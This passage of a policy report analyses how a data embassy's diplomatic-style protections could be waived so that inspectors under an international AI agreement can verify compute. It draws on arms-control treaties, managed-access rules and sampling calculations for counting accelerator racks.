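A guest state can waive its own protection, so the simplest lawful way into a data embassy is for that state to promise access in advance. Arms-control negotiators have often had to arrange inspections of one state's facilities on another's territory. They mostly made the state that controlled the facility responsible for access and required the host state to help inspectors reach it.

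Their treaties covered missile bases, tanks, chemical plants and nuclear sites, not premises under diplomatic-style protection, so they are more useful for dividing duties between two states than for wording a waiver, which is a guest state's binding surrender of a protection for stated purposes.

### Facilities abroad in four arms-control regimes

The most complete rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The annex uses "Host State" for the country where a facility stands and "inspected State Party" for the country it belongs to. If both have joined the convention, the inspected state must provide access and the host must facilitate the visit. The inspectorate notifies both states at the same time. The host must let the team into the country immediately and help it reach the site within 12 hours.

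Each state consents once, by joining the treaty, and has no veto over individual visits. It can strike names from the list of inspectors, but only before it receives notice of an inspection. The inspected state may send escorts, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host add its own where appropriate, provided the escorts don't delay the team. If the inspectors cannot get in, the inspected state is responsible, although a host that delayed them at the airport would breach its own duty.

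The annex also covers states outside the Convention. If the host has not joined, the inspected state must take "all necessary measures" to get the inspectors admitted. If the host has joined but the site is under the control of a state that has not, the host must make the same effort on behalf of both. In either case, a state that fails to secure access must show that it took all necessary measures. This is fair to a host that cannot deliver access, but it still leaves the site uninspected.

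The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles had only two parties, the United States and the Soviet Union, but American missiles were based in Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, West Germany and the United Kingdom. Three days after the two signed it, those five countries agreed to admit Soviet inspectors. Their agreement with Washington, published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office as *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1991), left the United States "fully responsible" to the Soviet Union for access to American sites, and the hosts promised only to facilitate the inspections.

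A host had 90 minutes to approve the inspectors' flight and had to get them to the site within nine hours of the Soviet Union naming it. The host could object to a proposed inspector only if that person had a criminal record or had previously been expelled. The United States chose the escorts, and the host could nominate one or more of them. The British government told Parliament that it would escort the inspectors throughout their stay, according to Hansard (1988), the parliamentary record. Britain also had the right to a briefing after each inspection, according to another answer in Hansard.

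Britain also gave its consent directly to the Soviet Union, in an exchange of letters printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1991). It granted the inspection rights in return for a Soviet promise to comply strictly with the inspection rules. Belgium exchanged similar notes in February 1988, according to a bill before the Belgian Chamber of Representatives (1988). The Soviet Union therefore had a promise from the host as well as from the state that owned the missiles. A guest state that did not want to join a whole AI agreement could use the same kind of exchange to give an inspectorate access to one site.

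The British and American agreements were to last thirteen years, and neither had a clause allowing early withdrawal. They had expired long before the United States gave notice in February 2019 that it was withdrawing from the missile treaty itself (*Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*).

In 1990 the NATO and Warsaw Pact states limited the tanks, artillery and aircraft they could keep in Europe, where many of the forces were foreign. The *Protocol on Inspection* (1990) to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe gave a state with forces abroad the rights and duties of the inspected state wherever the only treaty-limited equipment present was its own. That state was "fully responsible" for the equipment's compliance, and both it and the host supplied escorts unless they agreed otherwise. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* explains that the United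 States and Canada were always in this position because they had no territory in the area covered.

No state could refuse an inspection of a declared site. A state could refuse a challenge inspection elsewhere on its territory, but then had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no limited equipment. If another state controlled the place, that state might have to give the assurance. An AI agreement with the same rule would have a serious gap, because a state that wanted to hide accelerators would put them at an undeclared site.

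Drafters should also avoid the protocol's rule on premises that one state used by agreement with another. The state using them had to cooperate only "to the extent consistent with the agreement on utilisation". In an AI agreement, that wording would restore any inviolability the hosting agreement had granted. Inspectors could enter the premises only when the state using them had a representative on the escort team, so a guest state could hold up a visit by not sending one. Russia left the treaty in 2023 and the NATO members then suspended it, but its text still shows how a hosting agreement can weaken an inspection right.

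Under Article III of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear safeguards apply to peaceful nuclear activities on a state's territory, "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere". A state therefore cannot escape inspection by building facilities abroad. It consents to inspection by concluding a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and its officials may accompany the inspectors. If it refuses access, the Agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

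The nuclear formula does not divide duties between the host state and the guest state. Applied to Estonia's data embassy, it would make both Luxembourg and Estonia responsible, and each could blame the other for a failed inspection. An AI agreement could use the nuclear formula to decide which sites it covers and the chemical rules to assign each state's duties. It would also have to specify whether it covers military computing, since the nuclear formula covers only peaceful activities.

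### What a guest state would have to waive

If Estonia let inspectors into its Luxembourg data embassy but waived nothing else, the separate protections for equipment, archives and communications in the text printed by the Chambre des Députés would remain. The inspectors could estimate the number of machines by counting the racks, but Estonia could still object if they opened a cabinet to read serial numbers, examined the usage logs or attached a test device to an accelerator. If it did object, the inspectors would not learn what the machines had been used for.

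An inspectorate might argue that Estonia must have intended the visit to be useful and therefore waived the rest by implication. That argument would be risky because, under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a state can waive a diplomat's immunity only expressly. Both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1987 basing agreement repeat this rule for inspectors' immunity. The rule protects people and not files, but arbitrators might well be just as cautious about archives.

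Waiving inviolability for the archives alone would not work either. Estonia could send its logs to the inspectorate electronically, but the inspectorate could not check that they covered every machine in the room. An inspector needs to compare the logs with the hardware, which requires a waiver for both.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have much broader rights. In routine inspections they have unimpeded access to the site, choose what to inspect, interview staff and examine the records they consider relevant. They can also bring their own approved equipment. A data embassy waiver would need to grant similar rights, and at a Saudi Private Hub it would probably also have to cover the staff's immunities.

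### Instruments for giving consent

A guest state could give its consent in several legal forms, which differ most in how easily somebody can take the consent back.

| Instrument | Time needed | How it could end | What it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override clause in the AI agreement | Probably years of negotiation | A party withdraws from the AI agreement | Every protection the clause names, at all the parties' sites |
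| Amendment to an existing hosting agreement | Months | Both states reverse it, or either ends the hosting agreement | Every protection, at one guest state's site |
| Condition in a new hosting agreement | Little extra, if part of the original negotiations | As the hosting agreement provides | Every protection, at the new site |
| Condition in a host statute | As long as the host's legislature takes | The host repeals it | Only what the host controls |
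| Standing advance consent | Days or weeks | The guest withdraws it, unless it has bound itself | Entry, plus any other protection it names |
| Consent visit by visit | Unpredictable | The guest refuses the next visit | Whatever the guest allows that day |

An override clause is the only instrument that could open many data embassies to inspection at once, but it would bind only the guest states that joined the agreement containing it. The clause would have to state that no privilege or immunity under another agreement limits an inspection, and explicitly name premises, equipment, archives and communications.

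Amending the Estonian agreement under Article 9 would probably take months, because both states would have to complete their domestic procedures. In 2017 the Luxembourg government took twelve weeks after signature just to send the original agreement to parliament.

The greater weakness of an amendment is that the same two states could cancel it. The 1987 basing agreement dealt with a similar problem by forbidding the United States to accept, without its hosts' consent, changes to the inspection rules that directly affected them. Estonia and Luxembourg could grant the right of access to the other parties to the AI agreement as well as to each other. Under Article 37 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, they could not then revoke it without those states' consent if they had intended it to be irrevocable.

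Inspection rights are easier to secure in a new hosting agreement, because the host can still refuse to provide the site. Saudi Arabia's draft law requires a treaty for every Private and Extended Hub, so the kingdom could put the same inspection clause in each one. A host statute could secure much of the same access at a Virtual Hub, where the host keeps its ordinary powers over the building and the machines, but a statute would not release the host from a treaty promise of inviolability. To give inspectors access to customer content at a Virtual Hub or in Bahrain, the customer's home state might also need a law ordering its disclosure.

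Standing advance consent is the quickest way to open an existing site. Article 3(2) requires "prior approval" but not a separate approval for each visit, so Estonia's authorised representative could approve in advance any team the inspectorate sends. The Estonian government should confirm this in a public declaration that also covers the equipment, archives and communications, in case the representative has no power to waive their protection.

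Such a declaration could bind Estonia. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But if the declaration did not specify how it could end, this could lead to a dispute over whether Estonia could withdraw it just before an inspection. A fixed notice period for withdrawal would avoid this.

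If a guest state consents visit by visit, it can refuse when it has something to hide. How much an inspectorate can learn from a refusal depends on how often honest states refuse. Suppose that one guest state in twenty is cheating and that cheating states always refuse. If honest states refuse one request in five, about 21 per cent of refusals come from cheating states (0.05 ÷ 0.24); if they refuse one in a hundred, about 84 per cent do. Case-by-case consent would therefore be more useful where refusals were already rare. It could also let states rehearse inspections while they negotiated a firmer arrangement.

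### Elements of a waiver clause

Whichever instrument the states choose, a clause that gave inspectors usable access would need to include these elements:

- The guest state gives up the inviolability of its premises and archives, their exemption from search, the immunity of its equipment and the confidentiality of its communications, as far as an inspection requires. The clause mentions usage logs, the contents of memory and rented machines, so that nobody has to argue about whether they are archives or equipment.
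- The waiver is only for checking the AI agreement. Police, tax authorities and creditors cannot rely on it, and inspectors may not pass them what they find.
- The guest state makes its promise to the inspectorate and the other parties as well as to the host.
- The inspectorate notifies the guest and the host together. The guest must open the site within a fixed number of hours, and silence counts as approval.
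- Once notice arrives, nobody may delete logs, wipe memory or move hardware until the inspection is over.
- The guest and the host may each send escorts, but the visit goes ahead without them. The host's escorts enter the protected room only if the guest invites them.
- The host provides visas and safe passage, and does not breach its duty to protect the premises by doing so.
- The inspectors' notes, copies and equipment are inviolable. Otherwise the host could seize from the inspectors what it may not take from the guest.
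- The guest may shield secrets under agreed rules for managed access, but must then offer other evidence that answers the inspectors' question.
- The guest must give several months' notice before ending the waiver and cannot end it during an inspection. If the hosting agreement ends first, the waiver lasts as long as the site's protections do.
- The clause identifies who decides disputes, and what happens to the site's power supply and new hardware if the guest refuses entry.

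The duty to preserve evidence matters more here than in most earlier treaties. When one party suspects another of cheating and requests a challenge inspection, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their access to the site. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the inspected state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. A data centre could delete its logs before the inspectors gained access, without any vehicle leaving. A shorter deadline would help, but even the nine hours of the 1987 agreement would be long enough to wipe a disk. The inspectorate would therefore want copies of the logs, or at least digital fingerprints of them, at regular intervals before it announced a visit.

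### The World Economic Forum's framework

Governments that negotiate new data embassies may well start from the World Economic Forum's Global Framework for Innovative and Trusted Digital Embassies. *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), which the Forum wrote with the consultancy Bain & Company, sets out the framework. The framework is not binding, and the Forum wants it to support negotiations between pairs of states, not replace their agreements.

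Several of its recommendations would help an inspectorate. Host and guest should define in advance any access or request for data by the host state or third parties, and should log each instance. An independent body, such as a joint commission, should regularly review telemetry (automatic measurements from the equipment), audit results and important changes to the site. Operators should commission independent audits and, where appropriate, AI safety evaluations suited to the sensitivity of the work, and should publish summaries of the findings.

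The framework does not provide for treaty inspectors. It leaves open who would sit on the joint commission, and if only the host and the guest did, no member would be responsible for protecting the other parties to an AI agreement. The audits are meant mainly to reassure the states and companies that use the site. The framework suggests publishing uptime, incident resolution time, and how easily work can move to another provider. An inspector could not use these measures to determine how many accelerators the site held or whether they had trained a large model.

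One of the Forum's principles would make inspection harder by permitting data embassies to use end-to-end encryption "without intermediary keys", so that neither the host nor a cloud company could decrypt the data for an inspector. This is a sensible protection against spying, but even a fully cooperative host could not make up for a guest state's refusal to provide the keys.

The omission of inspectors is unsurprising, because the contributors the Forum lists come mainly from technology companies, investors, universities and public bodies that promote technology, and none is from an arms-control inspectorate. Negotiators could add them without changing the framework's structure by naming treaty inspectors among the third parties whose access the agreement defines and logs, and by giving the inspectorate a seat on the joint commission. The access log would also protect the guest state by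 showing which files the inspectors had opened.

### Why a guest state might refuse

A guest state's most serious reason to refuse is the risk of espionage. A data embassy may hold a population register, court files or the weights of a valuable model, and an inspector who could read usage logs might be able to copy other data too. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications.

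Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection team may not include nationals of the requesting state or the inspected state. The Convention does not exclude the host's nationals, and a guest state might want an AI agreement to exclude them. The inspected state may take measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. Under the 1987 basing agreement, the host and the United States could examine the inspectors' equipment and impound anything unrelated to the inspection.

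Estonia could reduce the risk further by keeping its registers and any AI cluster in separate rooms and fully waiving protection only for the cluster's room. Inspectors would still need some assurance that the register room held no accelerators. A brief look inside might be enough, since they would have no reason to read anything there. A state that ran its land registry and commercial AI training on the same machines would have a weaker claim that inspection endangered the registry.

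Estonia might object to Russian inspectors in particular, since fear of Russia is one reason the data embassy exists. The Chemical Weapons Convention would meet this concern because it lets a state reject an inspector without giving a reason. But a state could block inspections by rejecting every inspector, without formally refusing an inspection. Under the Convention, the problem is referred to the Executive Council if too few inspectors remain. The 1987 agreement limited the grounds for objection more strictly, which made obstruction harder but would have given Estonia less protection.

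Guest states may also worry about precedent. If Estonia admitted AI inspectors, Luxembourg's police or a foreign creditor might ask for the same access, and other hosts might offer weaker protection in future. Careful wording can largely prevent a waiver from setting a legal precedent. The 1961 Convention already treats waivers narrowly, so a state that lets a civil case against its diplomat proceed has not thereby allowed the court to enforce its judgment. In the 1987 agreement, the five hosts stated that they accepted no duties under the missile treaty beyond those they had expressly agreed to.

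However the waiver is worded, a government that has opened its data embassy once may come under political pressure from others to open it again. The best reply is that a guest state in the AI agreement would already have to admit inspectors to its data centres at home, so the waiver would only extend the same treatment to its site abroad.

Small states that rely on foreign data centres might fear that inspectors would visit them more often than states with enough land and power at home. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped a foreign army's share of the declared-site inspections in a host country at its share of the inspectable sites there. Under the same rule, if guest states controlled a quarter of Saudi Arabia's declared AI sites, they would receive at most a quarter of its routine inspections. An AI agreement would have to exempt inspections based on specific suspicion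 from the cap, or a guest state could cheat safely once the quota was full.

A company in an Extended Hub might object to an inspection even if its government did not. Inviolability would come from a treaty between states, so the guest state could waive it without the company's permission. But the company's contract or its home country's constitution might limit searches of its property. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state to take such constitutional limits into account, as long as it doesn't use them to hide a violation. A guest state could avoid most disputes by making consent to inspection a condition of the company's use of the hub.

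### Guest states outside the agreement

A guest state that has not joined the AI agreement has no obligations to its parties under it, so the host has to bargain for access. The Chemical Weapons Convention's duty to take all necessary measures is a reasonable standard for existing data embassies. Luxembourg could ask Estonia to consent, propose a visit under strict limits, and refuse to supply more space or power until Estonia agreed.

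The standard should be higher for a new data embassy. A host that joined the AI agreement and then granted inviolability without an inspection clause could hardly claim that it had taken all necessary measures. The agreement could make this explicit by forbidding its parties to host large numbers of accelerators under inviolability unless the guest state had accepted inspection.

Before it handed over the room, a host could demand that the guest state:

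- give the inspectorate a direct promise of access, as Britain gave the Soviet Union;
- keep its accelerators in a separate hall, and agree on how many it may install;
- let the host or the inspectorate check each delivery of chips before it enters the protected premises;
- accept that the host may stop deliveries, and then reduce the power supply, if the guest refuses an inspection.

The last demand would give the host a remedy that did not require forced entry. A 1999 revision of the European arms treaty, published by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), offers a model. Where the presence of foreign weapons depended on the host's consent, that consent had to be explicit, given in advance and still in effect. The revision never entered into force, but a host could similarly make its consent to accelerators lapse if the guest state turned inspectors away. The accelerators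 would still be on inviolable premises, so the host would have to enforce the lapse through its control of the electricity supply.

A guest state is most likely to accept such terms when it has few other hosts to choose from. Hosts compete for customers, and a Gulf state that insisted on inspections might lose an AI company to a neighbour that did not. If both had joined the AI agreement, a common rule on new hubs would remove the neighbour's advantage. If the neighbour had not joined, the parties could still refuse to sell it accelerators for uninspected hubs, but this would work only if they controlled most of the supply.

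## Managed access inside a protected data centre

Managed access lets a guest state admit inspectors without revealing the secrets that make it reluctant to admit them. The state and the inspectors agree on what the inspectors may see and do. The state may hide anything irrelevant to the treaty, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came to answer.

The most detailed rules for managed access are in Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces them. Article 7 of the Model Additional Protocol, a 1997 text that widened the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection powers, contains a shorter rule. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints it.

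### Rules and time limits

A state that requests a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention must name the site and describe the suspected breach. If the inspected state never declared the site, it can first dispute the perimeter, the boundary within which the inspectors will work. It may propose a wider boundary, but that boundary must include the whole area in the request.

| Stage | Chemical challenge inspection, undeclared site | Chemical challenge inspection, most declared sites | Additional Protocol |
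|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 12 hours before the team arrives in the country | 12 hours before the team arrives in the country | 24 hours before access, or 2 hours if inspectors are visiting the site anyway |
| Reaching the perimeter | Within 36 hours of arrival | Within 24 hours of arrival | No separate stage |
| Negotiating the perimeter | Up to 72 hours at the site | Normally none | None |
| Entry | Within 108 hours of arrival | After a briefing of up to 3 hours | When the notice period ends |
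| Length of visit | 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more | 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more | No fixed limit, but normally in working hours |

A state that used all the time it is allowed could delay entry to an undeclared site for five days after notice. For most declared sites, the limit is 39 hours. An AI agreement should therefore require guest states to declare their large sites abroad, so that inspectors don't lose days negotiating a boundary that the hosting agreement already sets.

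Chemical weapons inspectors can start work outside the perimeter before they are allowed in. They may photograph the exits and, subject to managed access, search departing vehicles, but they may not search people or private cars. That exemption would be a serious gap at a data centre because someone could carry out a model's weights. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone.

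Once the inspectors are inside, the inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off displays. It can limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. It can also insist on random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a set number of buildings, or of rooms and containers within a building, and see only those. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site.

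Some of these protections suit a data centre better than others. Logging off the computers protects a chemical plant's business files without hiding its reactors, but in a data centre the computers are what the inspectors came to examine. The limit on sample analysis is more useful, because inspectors' checks of a usage log could likewise be limited to yes-or-no answers. Random selective access applies directly, since inspectors can open a random sample of racks.

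A state that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the suspicion by other means. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors' report must also assess how far the state cooperated, so other governments would learn if a state had covered half its building.

The Convention allows for constitutional limits on searches, and American law on nuclear inspections shows how such limits can work in practice. According to OpenJurist's *22 USC 8122*, nuclear inspectors and their official escorts must show their credentials to whoever is in charge of a site, and a court warrant can narrow what they may do there. At a data embassy, it could be unclear which state's court should issue the warrant. The guest state's law applies inside a Saudi Extended Hub, but the guest state's officers could not enforce a warrant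 on Saudi territory without the kingdom's permission. If the company running the hub refused entry, the inspectors might have a valid warrant that nobody present could enforce. This is another reason to get the company's consent before it installs its chips.

Article 7 of the Additional Protocol lets a state ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that could help others build nuclear weapons. The arrangements must still allow the Agency to obtain "credible assurance of the absence of undeclared nuclear materials and activities" at the site. The state can also tell the Agency in advance where it expects to ask for managed access. A guest state could do the same when it declares a data hall, by marking the racks that hold its registers. The inspectorate could then object months before a visit rather than when inspectors arrive.

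Nuclear inspectors normally have to give the state a chance to explain a discrepancy before they ask for access, but they can skip this if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Inspectors under an AI agreement would need the same exception, since a state could use the time to delete logs.

No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997. The rules for these inspections were carefully negotiated, but there is therefore no public record of how well they work against a hostile state. Practice exercises provide some evidence.

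### The UK–Norway exercises

Between 2008 and 2010, Britain and Norway rehearsed how inspectors might watch a state dismantle a nuclear weapon without learning how to build one. An AI inspector has a similar problem, because they have to learn something about a model or dataset without seeing it.

*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes the main exercise, held in Norway in June 2009. In the scenario, Torland, an invented nuclear-armed state with ten remaining bombs, invited inspectors from Luvania, an invented state with none, to follow the dismantling of one bomb. Norway and the United Kingdom swapped their real roles, so Norwegians played the nuclear power and Britons the inspectors. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium.

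The hosts checked identities, took away phones and watches, covered sensitive objects, marked off forbidden areas and released the inspectors' notes only after reading them. They supplied all the equipment in the high-security area, and their own staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. The inspectors could use their own computers in a separate room in a low-security area.

To stop the hosts from swapping the seals, the inspectors coated each one with glue mixed with glitter. The glitter set in a random pattern, which they photographed and later compared with a second photograph. The exercise plan placed cameras where they would film nothing secret, such as at exits that the hosts had promised not to use.

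The two countries also built an information barrier, a device that takes a secret measurement and shows only whether it passes a test. A detector measured the radiation from a closed container. A green light meant the container held enough of the declared material, and a red light meant it held too little or none. The device then deleted the data. It worked all four times the inspectors used it.

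By the end, the inspectors were highly confident that they had followed the same object throughout, and the hosts were satisfied that they had given away no secrets. But some seals peeled off the painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts, so some of them could have taken measurements unsupervised. The inspectors also could not confirm that the object they started with was the declared bomb. The organisers called this the "initialization problem" and did not solve it.

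For a follow-up in December 2010, the organisers told the hosts to act inexperienced with inspections, to react instead of helping, and to put security first. The British played the hosts this time, at a site belonging to their Atomic Weapons Establishment. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012), the hosts refused to hand over maps and allowed two visits of 75 minutes, with four inspectors on each. The inspectors thought the 75 minutes covered only the room with the container, but the hosts meant the whole building, so the inspectors lost much of their time to the required change of clothes.

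The hosts again supplied the equipment, but the inspectors chose two sets of seals at random. They took one set away for destructive testing and watched the hosts carry the other towards the container. Both sides lost sight of the second set at times on the way. The inspectors achieved their objectives but had little confidence in the results, and they could not work out the routes somebody might have used to remove material.

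The initiative concluded that a cooperative host raises the inspectors' confidence. That is plausible, but the organisers also changed the site, the roles, the task and the length of the visit, so the comparison cannot show how much the hosts' attitude mattered. Neither exercise tested whether inspectors would catch a real attempt to cheat. In a separate American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011, participants' trust in the process was also easy to disrupt, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

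The lesson for a data embassy is to settle small details in advance. An AI agreement that allowed inspectors "six hours on the premises" could cause the same dispute as the 75 minutes did, unless it specified whether the time started at the gate or at the first rack.

### An inspection of a data embassy

Existing technology would be enough for most of an inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to verify compliance with AI rules, rates physical inspection as deployable now, though labour-intensive. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if states let them in.

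Suppose Estonia has added a protected hall to its Luxembourg site, with 1,200 racks of 32 H100 accelerators each. The 38,400 chips would be slightly more than needed to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. Suppose also that both states have joined an AI agreement and Estonia has accepted a waiver clause. The table shows what the waiver would have to cover at each step if the 2017 agreement's protections applied to the new hall.

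| Step | Protection engaged | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, and a freeze on deletions | Archives (Article 6), because Estonia can no longer manage its files freely | Estonia's |
| Entry under escort | Inviolability of the premises (Article 3) | Estonia's for the hall, Luxembourg's for the country and the building |
| Perimeter check | None in the rest of the building; couriers and communications (Article 6) for anything leaving the hall | Luxembourg's outside the hall, Estonia's for its couriers and cables |
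| Rack count | Inviolability and exemption from search (Article 3) | Estonia's |
| Chip identification | Exemption from search and immunity of equipment (Articles 3 and 5); archives if inspectors read the numbers through software | Estonia's, and the owner's if the chips are rented |
| Seals and cameras | Premises, equipment and archives (Articles 3, 5 and 6) | Estonia's, continuing after the visit |
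| Questions to the logs | Inviolability of archives (Article 6) | Estonia's, given expressly |

The inspectorate notifies Estonia and Luxembourg at the same time. Within minutes, Estonia sends a hash of its usage logs, which is a short string of characters computed from the files. The hash reveals nothing useful about their contents, but it changes completely if anyone alters a single entry. Estonia can still delete the logs after that, but it can no longer pass off an edited version as the original.

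Luxembourg's officials take the team to the door of the hall and stop there unless Estonia invites them in. Estonian escorts check identities and collect phones. Neither side has much reason to trust the other's instruments, so they could adapt the random choice from the 2010 exercise. The team would bring two identical sets of equipment, and the Estonians would pick one to take apart and let the team use the other.

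Next, the inspectors walk round the outside of the hall and compare it with the floor plans. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends this check, which it borrows from nuclear inspections, because a data centre could have a hidden room full of undeclared chips. Luxembourg can open the neighbouring rooms under its own law. The inspectors also trace each cable and cooling pipe through the walls so they can ask Estonia about any missing from the plans.

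Inspectors also have to watch what leaves the hall. Diplomatic law forbids the host to open or detain the bags of Estonia's couriers, and a bag could easily hold a drive containing a model's weights. Estonia might be unwilling to let anyone open its bags, but it could agree to send no couriers until the inspection was over. That would help only during the visit, since a courier could have carried the weights out before it began.

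Once inside, the inspectors can quickly count the 1,200 racks to work out how much equipment the hall could contain. They also need to open some, because a rack may be half empty or hold faster chips than Estonia declared. Estonia may cover screens and customer names, but not whole rows of racks, unless it offers some other way to show what is in them.

Heat sinks or cooling plates cover the accelerators inside the servers and hide their markings. The quickest check is to have each server report its chips' serial numbers, but Estonia controls the server's software and could make it report false ones. The inspectors could therefore read the numbers electronically in every rack they open, and ask Estonian technicians to remove a few chips so they can compare the markings with the list. They might also take a chip away for a laboratory to cut open. Estonia would have to erase the server's storage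 first, or removing the chip could lead to a dispute over the inviolability of archives.

After the visit, seals and cameras help to show that nobody has moved or altered the chips. The inspectors could put glitter seals on server casings and on the doors of empty racks, but not on painted walls. Technicians constantly replace failed parts and would have to break seals to do so. Each repair would need a record and a new seal, and the old part would have to stay in a locked store until the next visit.

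Cameras should face the doors, the loading bay and the parts store, not the screens. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would require permanent inspection of large AI sites, cites nuclear safeguards as a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals for those safeguards. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspection of data centres as relatively established and intrusive mainly during setup.

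If Estonia stores video from its data embassy in the hall, the recordings become Estonian archives, and the inspectors may need permission to watch them. The waiver should make the recordings the inspectorate's property and let the inspectorate send them out. Article 14 of the Additional Protocol already obliges states to protect such transmissions, including automatic ones.

The inspectors would check the logs last. American regulations published on eCFR let nuclear inspectors see a site's records through the government team that accompanies them, for instance on a computer. Estonia's escorts could similarly run agreed searches while the inspectors watched. These searches could check, for example, whether any job had used more than five million chip-hours, or whether the logged hours matched the hours the hall was running, without anyone needing to see file names or the text of queries.

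### How many racks to open

Opening all 1,200 racks would take too long, so the inspectors choose some at random. Suppose that a number of racks, D, out of a total of N breach the declaration, for example because they hold undeclared chips. If the inspectors open n racks, their chance of finding at least one breach is

1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that every rack they open is one of the honest ones. A good approximation for the number they must open to have a 95 per cent chance of success is

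n ≈ (1 − 0.05^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

If 60 of the 1,200 racks breach the declaration, the approximation gives 0.0487 × 1,170.5, or about 57 racks to inspect. Under the exact formula, 57 is just enough, while 56 would give a 94.7 per cent chance of detection. If only 12 racks breach it, the approximation gives 0.2209 × 1,194.5, or 263.9, and the exact formula gives 264. If only one rack breaches it, the inspectors would have to open 1,140 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

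Like the earlier estimate for tampered chips, these figures assume that the inspectors pick the sample and recognise every breach they see. The inspectors must also have a complete list of racks and be equally likely to choose any of them, and Estonia must not be able to change a rack after learning that it has been chosen. If the inspectors recognised only four breaches in five, they would need to check about 72 racks instead of 57 to find one of the 60. The calculation also does not cover chips in another room.

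If a pair of inspectors needs 20 minutes for each rack, 57 racks would take 19 hours and 264 would take 88 hours, which is longer than a whole challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the restrictions of the 2010 exercise, four inspectors working in two pairs could finish six racks in a 75-minute visit, so 57 racks would take them ten visits even if they lost no time changing clothes.

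Inspectors need to open more racks if even a small breach would be dangerous. Sixty racks hold 1,920 H100s, which would take about four years to complete 10^26 operations, and twelve racks would take more than twenty years. If 10^26 operations is the only limit in the agreement, and the undeclared chips are no faster than H100s, opening 57 racks is probably enough. But 1,920 H100s could reach 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold, in about five months. Scher and Thiergart also warn that developers may become able to spread one training run over many small clusters, in which case a state could hide a few racks at each of its sites.

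Repeated visits would help inspectors detect small breaches. A single sample of 57 racks has about a 44 per cent chance of finding one of 12 bad ones. If the inspectors drew a new sample each time and Estonia left the bad racks in place, five visits would raise that chance to about 95 per cent.

### What the chips computed

Confirming what the chips have been doing is the hardest part of the inspection, because the inspectors can't take away the data or the weights and the evidence comes from machines that Estonia controls. The yes-or-no searches protect Estonia's secrets well, but their answers can be no more reliable than the logs being searched.

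The inspectors can test the logs by having some of the work repeated. They choose a short stretch of a declared training run at random, and Estonia loads the saved model, the data and the code onto an isolated computer in the hall. The computer repeats the stretch and compares the result with the saved one. Only a pass or a fail leaves the room. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the results may not match exactly even if the logs are accurate. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that accepts small numerical differences in the results and checks that nobody has altered the records.

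A pass shows that the stretch happened as Estonia described, but it does not rule out other computation. To do that, the inspectors have to account for the chips' time. Over 90 days, the 38,400 chips provide about 83 million chip-hours, and a run of 10^26 operations needs about 69 million if the chips work at 40 per cent of their peak speed. If the inspectors verified honest uses for more than 16 per cent of those chip-hours, too few would remain for such a run. But a cheating state could spread the run over a year, when the hall provides about 336 million chip-hours. The inspectors would then have to account for 79 per cent of them, or more if Estonia used its chips more efficiently than they assumed.

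Scher and Thiergart consider this kind of accounting promising but difficult, mainly because both sides would have to trust the computer that repeats the work. In the method from *Trusting What You Cannot See*, the work runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that is meant to keep out even the machine's owner. That may be enough for a customer checking on a cloud company, but it is less convincing between rival states, because one of them or its ally may have made the chip.

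Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, June 2026) describes a system meant to avoid the need for any chip that both sides trust. Devices on the cables compute hashes of everything that enters or leaves a group of servers, and send only the hashes to the inspectorate. Estonia keeps the original data. The inspectorate can later pick some of the hashes and require Estonia to feed the matching data into an isolated room on the site. There, one computer trusted by Estonia and another trusted by the inspectorate each repeat the computation. If their results agree, a minimal verdict leaves the room. If Estonia cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check.

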